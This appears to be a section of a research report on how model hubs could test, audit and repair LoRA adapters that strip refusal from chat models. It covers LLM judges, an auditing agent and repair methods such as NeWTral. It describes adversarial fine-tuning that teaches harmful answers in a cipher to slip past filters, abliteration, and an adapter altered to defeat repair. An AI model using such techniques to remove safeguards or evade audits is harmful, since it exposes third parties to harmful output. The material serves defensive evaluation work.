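These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because a difficult prompt is difficult for both. A tester who wanted only an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would need about 90 prompts per model.

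Twenty prompts are enough to detect drastic cases. An adapter like Dana's would comply with about 19 of them, while a base model that complies 11% of the time would almost never comply with as many as 10. A hub could start with 20 prompts, flag the obvious cases and use the longer test for the rest.

### Judging the answers

Nobody can read 330 answers for every upload, so testers usually have a language model decide which answers are harmful. Its mistakes change the measured rate. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, a model with a true rate t gets a measured rate of

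st + f(1 − t)

*SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge's labels on 500 answers by hand. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 answers that people considered safe, so f was about 14%, and missed only 3 of the 186 harmful ones. With this judge, true rates of 11% and 27% would be measured as 23% and 37%. In all 43 wrongly flagged answers, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same topic, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. The answers came from models that take audio input, so the error rates may not apply to other models.

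Using the same judge for both models removes part of this error, but not all of it if the adapter changes the style of the refusals. An insurance adapter might make the model explain its refusals at length, and this judge would then report a loss of safety that hadn't happened.

Judges did worse in other evaluations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, on 6,442 answers that people had checked, language-model judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip and overstated how often attacks succeeded. Those answers came from adversarial attacks and are probably harder to judge than answers to plain requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit harms such as violence. A hub that used judges to test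 adapters for banking or insurance would be relying on them in one of their weakest areas.

The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate as much as the choice of adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers in three ways. The average attack success rate was 67% with a general safety model, 55% with a specialised classifier and 87% with a search for refusal phrases.

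The phrase search is the crudest of the three, since it counts any answer without words like "I can't help" as compliance, including evasive answers and nonsense. Safety models can make a similar mistake, as one did with the incoherent text in Paul's experiment. In part of their study, Arazzi and colleagues avoided this by counting an answer as harmful only if it was also coherent. Because a broken adapter is a different problem from a dangerous one, a tester could also report refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

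### The cost of testing a whole hub

Arazzi and colleagues put the number of adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands. Testing 300,000 of them with 330 prompts each would mean generating and judging about 100 million answers. Testing 1,000 new adapters a day would add 330,000 answers daily.

The hub needs to test each base model only once, and it can keep the model in memory while it swaps adapters in and out. Weight-based detectors could screen adapters first using little compute, but any safety-removing adapter they wrongly cleared would never reach the behavioural test.

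### An agent that looks for hidden attacks

A fixed list of questions can miss harmful behaviour that an adapter's publisher has hidden. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) searched for such behaviour with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to check next. They had in mind companies such as OpenAI that let customers fine-tune the companies' models.

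The agent could read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and run HEx-PHI, a public set of 330 harmful prompts. It could also alter those prompts to suit a suspected attack and write its own programs. It then scored the fine-tuned model's risk from 0 to 10.

The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five ordinary fine-tunes of OpenAI models, auditing each 20 times. The table shows how many audits of the attacks raised an alert at a score threshold that allowed a 1% false positive rate.

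| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The 330 harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| All tools, including altered prompts and programs | 56.2% |

One attack shows why the training data was so useful. The attackers had trained the model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, which an agent without the data would have had no reason to try. The agent, which had the data, worked out the cipher from a few training examples, asked a harmful question in it and decoded the answer.

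A hub has the adapter and can normally get the base model, but it usually lacks the training data. It has that data only if the publisher supplies it, and a dishonest publisher can supply a different dataset. The realistic figures for a hub are therefore closer to the first two rows of the table than to the last.

Those two rows make adapters like Dana's look harder to detect than they are, though. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, because customers of a fine-tuning service have to get harmful training past the company's filters. Someone who trains an adapter at home has no filter to evade. A general loss of refusal would show up in the model's answers to plain harmful prompts.

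The false positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless fine-tunes and the researchers chose the threshold using the same audits. Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent or helpful. A hub that wants to find accidental losses of refusal may want an alert for a model like that.

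An audit that used only the training data and queries to the models took several minutes and cost about $1. When a second-level agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Doing this for every upload would cost a hub with 1,000 uploads a day more than $10,000 daily.

### Tests of public fine-tunes

Researchers made the models in that experiment themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested 12 models that other people had published on Hugging Face, all related to two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They chose well-documented models with a range of purposes and training methods, including LoRA, so the sample isn't representative of Hugging Face as a whole.

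They scored each model on four measures using 15 public benchmarks. The table shows the difference from the original chat model in percentage points. Positive values are improvements, so a positive value in the third column means the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

| | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
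| Llama, average of 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama "Abliterated" | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen, average of 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Qwen "hh_harmful" | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |

Fine-tuning affected safety unevenly, and the biggest average losses were in general ability and, for Qwen, in accepting harmless requests. One of the eight Llama models is the original pretrained model, which never had the chat model's safety training and scored 17.5 points lower on harmful requests. Excluding that model, the average loss falls to 3.1 points on harmful requests and 0.6 on cyberattacks.

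The result for the "Abliterated" model is surprising because its publisher removed refusal on purpose. One possible reason is that the original Llama chat model already often failed to refuse. It scored only 55.8 out of 100 on harmful requests, an average attack success rate of 44% on benchmarks that included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

Another possible reason is poor judging. Han and Takahashi used a majority vote of three language models, which all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Some answers that opened with "I'm sorry but I cannot assist" were labeled successful attacks. When they tried each judge alone, the choice of judge could reverse their finding on whether a repair improved safety. A difference of 1.9 points from such a test is weak evidence that the model still refuses.

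They also looked for a quicker check by measuring how far each model's internal direction for refusal had turned from the original model's. This measure was only weakly related to the four scores, so they recommend testing behaviour instead.

### Who sets the pass mark

Neither study settles how much loss of refusal is too much. Egler and colleagues leave the threshold to the company that runs the fine-tuning service, and Han and Takahashi leave the decision to release or block a model to each organisation's policy.

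A hub could set an absolute limit on an adapter's attack success rate or a limit relative to the base model. If it rejected every adapter with a rate above 20%, nearly every adapter made for the small Llama model would fail on these benchmarks, including those that made it safer. A relative limit, such as a rise of no more than 10 points, judges only the change the adapter caused. But it would pass an adapter for a base model that already answers most harmful requests.

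A hub could publish the results for both models instead of choosing a single limit. A school could then demand a very low absolute rate, and a company that tests safety filters could ignore the rate. This would help people who don't want refusal removed, but it would also help people who do want it removed find the adapters that work best. The hub would still need its own limit to protect third parties from those users.

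### Changes beyond refusal

A harmful-request test can also miss other effects of removing refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026) compared two ordinary chat models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen, with abliterated versions by a single publisher. Fafuła gave each model the same material about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and had it predict whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. Together, the four models made 21,600 predictions.

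Predicting share prices isn't a harmful request, and neither original model ever refused. But the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that the models would become more optimistic before collecting the data. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen, so the side effects of the same kind of edit depend on the model.

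The Qwen versions followed instructions equally well, so a loss of ability doesn't seem to explain these changes. None of the models could predict the market, so the optimism didn't reflect insight into it either.

These were complete models rather than LoRA adapters, and two pairs are too few to show how common such shifts are. But someone who wants an adapter only to stop unnecessary refusals might also get a model that makes different decisions about loans or insurance claims. Detecting that would require testing the model on the tasks it is meant to do.

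### Early attempts to repair adapters

When package scanners find malware, the registry deletes the package. An adapted model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still be very good at a legitimate task, such as writing insurance letters, so several research groups have tried to restore its refusals while preserving that skill.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, used the difference between two versions of a base model. For each matrix, they subtracted the weights of the pretrained version, which has no safety training, from those of the chat version:

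V = W_chat − W_pretrained

They treated V as a record of what safety training had changed. Their method multiplies the adapter's correction BA by a matrix built from V. This step, called a projection, keeps mainly the part of the correction that lies in the same directions as V. The method replaces the original correction with the projected one only if the two differ too much.

They first trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 3.03% to 95.76%. Projection brought it back to 3.03%, but deleting the adapter would have worked just as well, since it contained nothing worth keeping. In a more useful test, they mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 conversation summaries. Projection lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 9%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8.

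In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead deleted the adapter layers that departed furthest from V. Their method, SPLoRA, did somewhat better than Safe LoRA on each of four models in a similar test. On Gemma, the hardest to repair, SPLoRA reduced attack success from 70% to 26%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 34%.

Both methods use one set of directions, computed once for each base model, to repair any adapter. Arazzi and colleagues tested whether one set is enough by training pairs of adapters for eight professional fields, such as medicine and law. One adapter in each pair learned from the field's data alone, and the other also learned from safety examples. The difference between the two was the correction the first one needed. The corrections for different fields had an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.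 A correction for a medical adapter would therefore do very little for a legal one.

### NeWTral

Arazzi and colleagues used their pairs to train NeWTral, a program that reads an unsafe adapter's weights and writes a safer version. It combines two neural networks. One makes small changes and preserves most of the adapter's expertise. The other makes large changes and tends to turn every adapter into the same cautious assistant. For each thin matrix, a third network chooses a number g between 0 and 1, and the result is

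(1 − g) × cautious edit + g × aggressive edit

The third network makes this choice using only the matrix's position in the model and simple statistics of the weights, such as their average and size. The user needs no training data.

Tests of NeWTral covered seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Adapters trained only on a field's data had an average attack success rate of 69.8%, compared with 1.4% for counterparts also trained on safety data. NeWTral reduced the rate to about 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' expertise, measured by how closely the repaired adapters' answers resembled the originals'. Accuracy on factual questions fell by an average of 3.7 points, slightly more than the 2.8 points lost by adapters trained on safety data from the start.

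The 69.8% figure should be read with caution because all seven base models were pretrained versions that had no refusal to begin with. The adapters failed to add safety training but had none to remove, so the experiment shows that NeWTral can give refusal to a model that never had it. When someone loads an adapter on a chat model, the adapter can remove refusal that the model already had. To repair such adapters, the researchers would have to train a new version of NeWTral for each chat model.

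The table compares the three methods. The last column comes from the later study, which tested Safe LoRA and NeWTral on pretrained models and SPLoRA on chat models.

| Method | Attack success in its own study | Attack success in the later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 95.8% → 3.0% | 71.4% → 53.7% |
| SPLoRA | 70.5% → 25.6% | 54.1% → 46.8% |
| NeWTral | About 70% → 13% | 71.4% → 10.5% |

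The older methods did much worse in the later comparison, which NeWTral's developers ran. The difference in tests may explain this. Hsu's and Ao's teams repaired chat models trained on harmful examples, while the adapters in the later comparison were mostly trained on professional material.

### Repairing adapters from a public hub

Arazzi and colleagues also tried NeWTral on 14 adapters from Hugging Face. Overall, the share of coherent, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a much smaller drop than in the main experiment. Twelve adapters improved, but by widely varying amounts. For one that gave risky financial advice, the share fell from 63% to 16%. The other two adapters got worse, by 4 and 6 points.

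After the repair, the answers to 207 of 1,000 harmful prompts changed from harmful to safe, but 61 changed from safe to harmful. Arazzi and colleagues therefore advise against relying on NeWTral where every answer has to be safe.

Five of the 14 adapters were made to remove refusal, so they are the closest match to adapters like Dana's. Their publishers had made them for chat models, but the researchers ran them on the pretrained versions, which had no refusal to remove. One of the five adapters improved from 80% to 42%. We can't tell from this how well NeWTral would restore refusal on the chat models.

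A publisher who has a copy of NeWTral can also defeat it. The researchers altered one adapter so that NeWTral's changes would return it to its unsafe state. After the repair, the altered adapter answered 85% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the unaltered one. The alteration pointed in almost the opposite direction to a normal safety correction, which might make it detectable, but the researchers did not build a detector.

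Han and Takahashi propose a simpler repair, which adds a second, very small adapter that strengthens refusal. They make it once from the chat model and add it to any model derived from the same base. On the eight Llama models, it raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, but three of them did worse on the average of all four measures. The adapter is also easy to misuse, because reversing its sign would weaken refusal.

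Repair is most useful to careless publishers and their users. A hub could offer a repaired copy next to the original, with test results for both, but Dana's users would choose the original.

### Signed test records

A repaired adapter is a new file, so test results for the old one don't apply to it. Even an unchanged adapter can behave differently under other settings. Fafuła found that one abliterated model's repository contained an outdated chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the text the model reads. The template had garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to repeat that model's entire run. An earlier pilot used different quantisation programs for the two versions of a model, which produced a finding that disappeared in the clean experiment.

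A signed test record could prevent confusion about what somebody tested. It would contain hashes or exact values for:

- the base model and the adapter, including its scaling factor
- the chat template, system instructions and settings for generating text
- the harmful and harmless prompts
- the judge and its instructions
- the numbers of refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers

An ordinary signature on this list would show who vouches for the result, and special hardware could add evidence that the test took place. Some processors have a protected area that can hash the files loaded into it and sign the hashes with a key that the machine's owner can't copy. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes how such a processor could certify that a score came from running a particular model on a particular set of test questions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses one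 hash to cover both a base model and its adapter, so nobody can pair the result with a different base.

The tester should also set the rules in advance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an agency sign and publish hashes of its model, scoring rules and prompt template before it evaluates applications. A hub could do the same with its test, so that it couldn't quietly change the pass mark for a popular publisher.

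*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that although such records tie a result to particular files and settings, a second run may not give the same output, partly because of rounding. This matters less here than for retraining an adapter, because a second tester doesn't need to get the same 330 answers, only a similar attack success rate.

A genuine test record would still be misleading if the test was easy. If publishers could choose their own prompts, they could pick ones that their adapters refuse, and if the hub's prompts were public, they could train adapters to refuse exactly those. The hub could keep its prompts secret, publish only their hash, and reveal the prompts when it replaced them. Outsiders could then check that every publisher had faced the same test. A backdoored adapter could still pass, because the prompts wouldn't contain its trigger. A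 result for one adapter also may not hold once someone combines it with other adapters or quantises the model.
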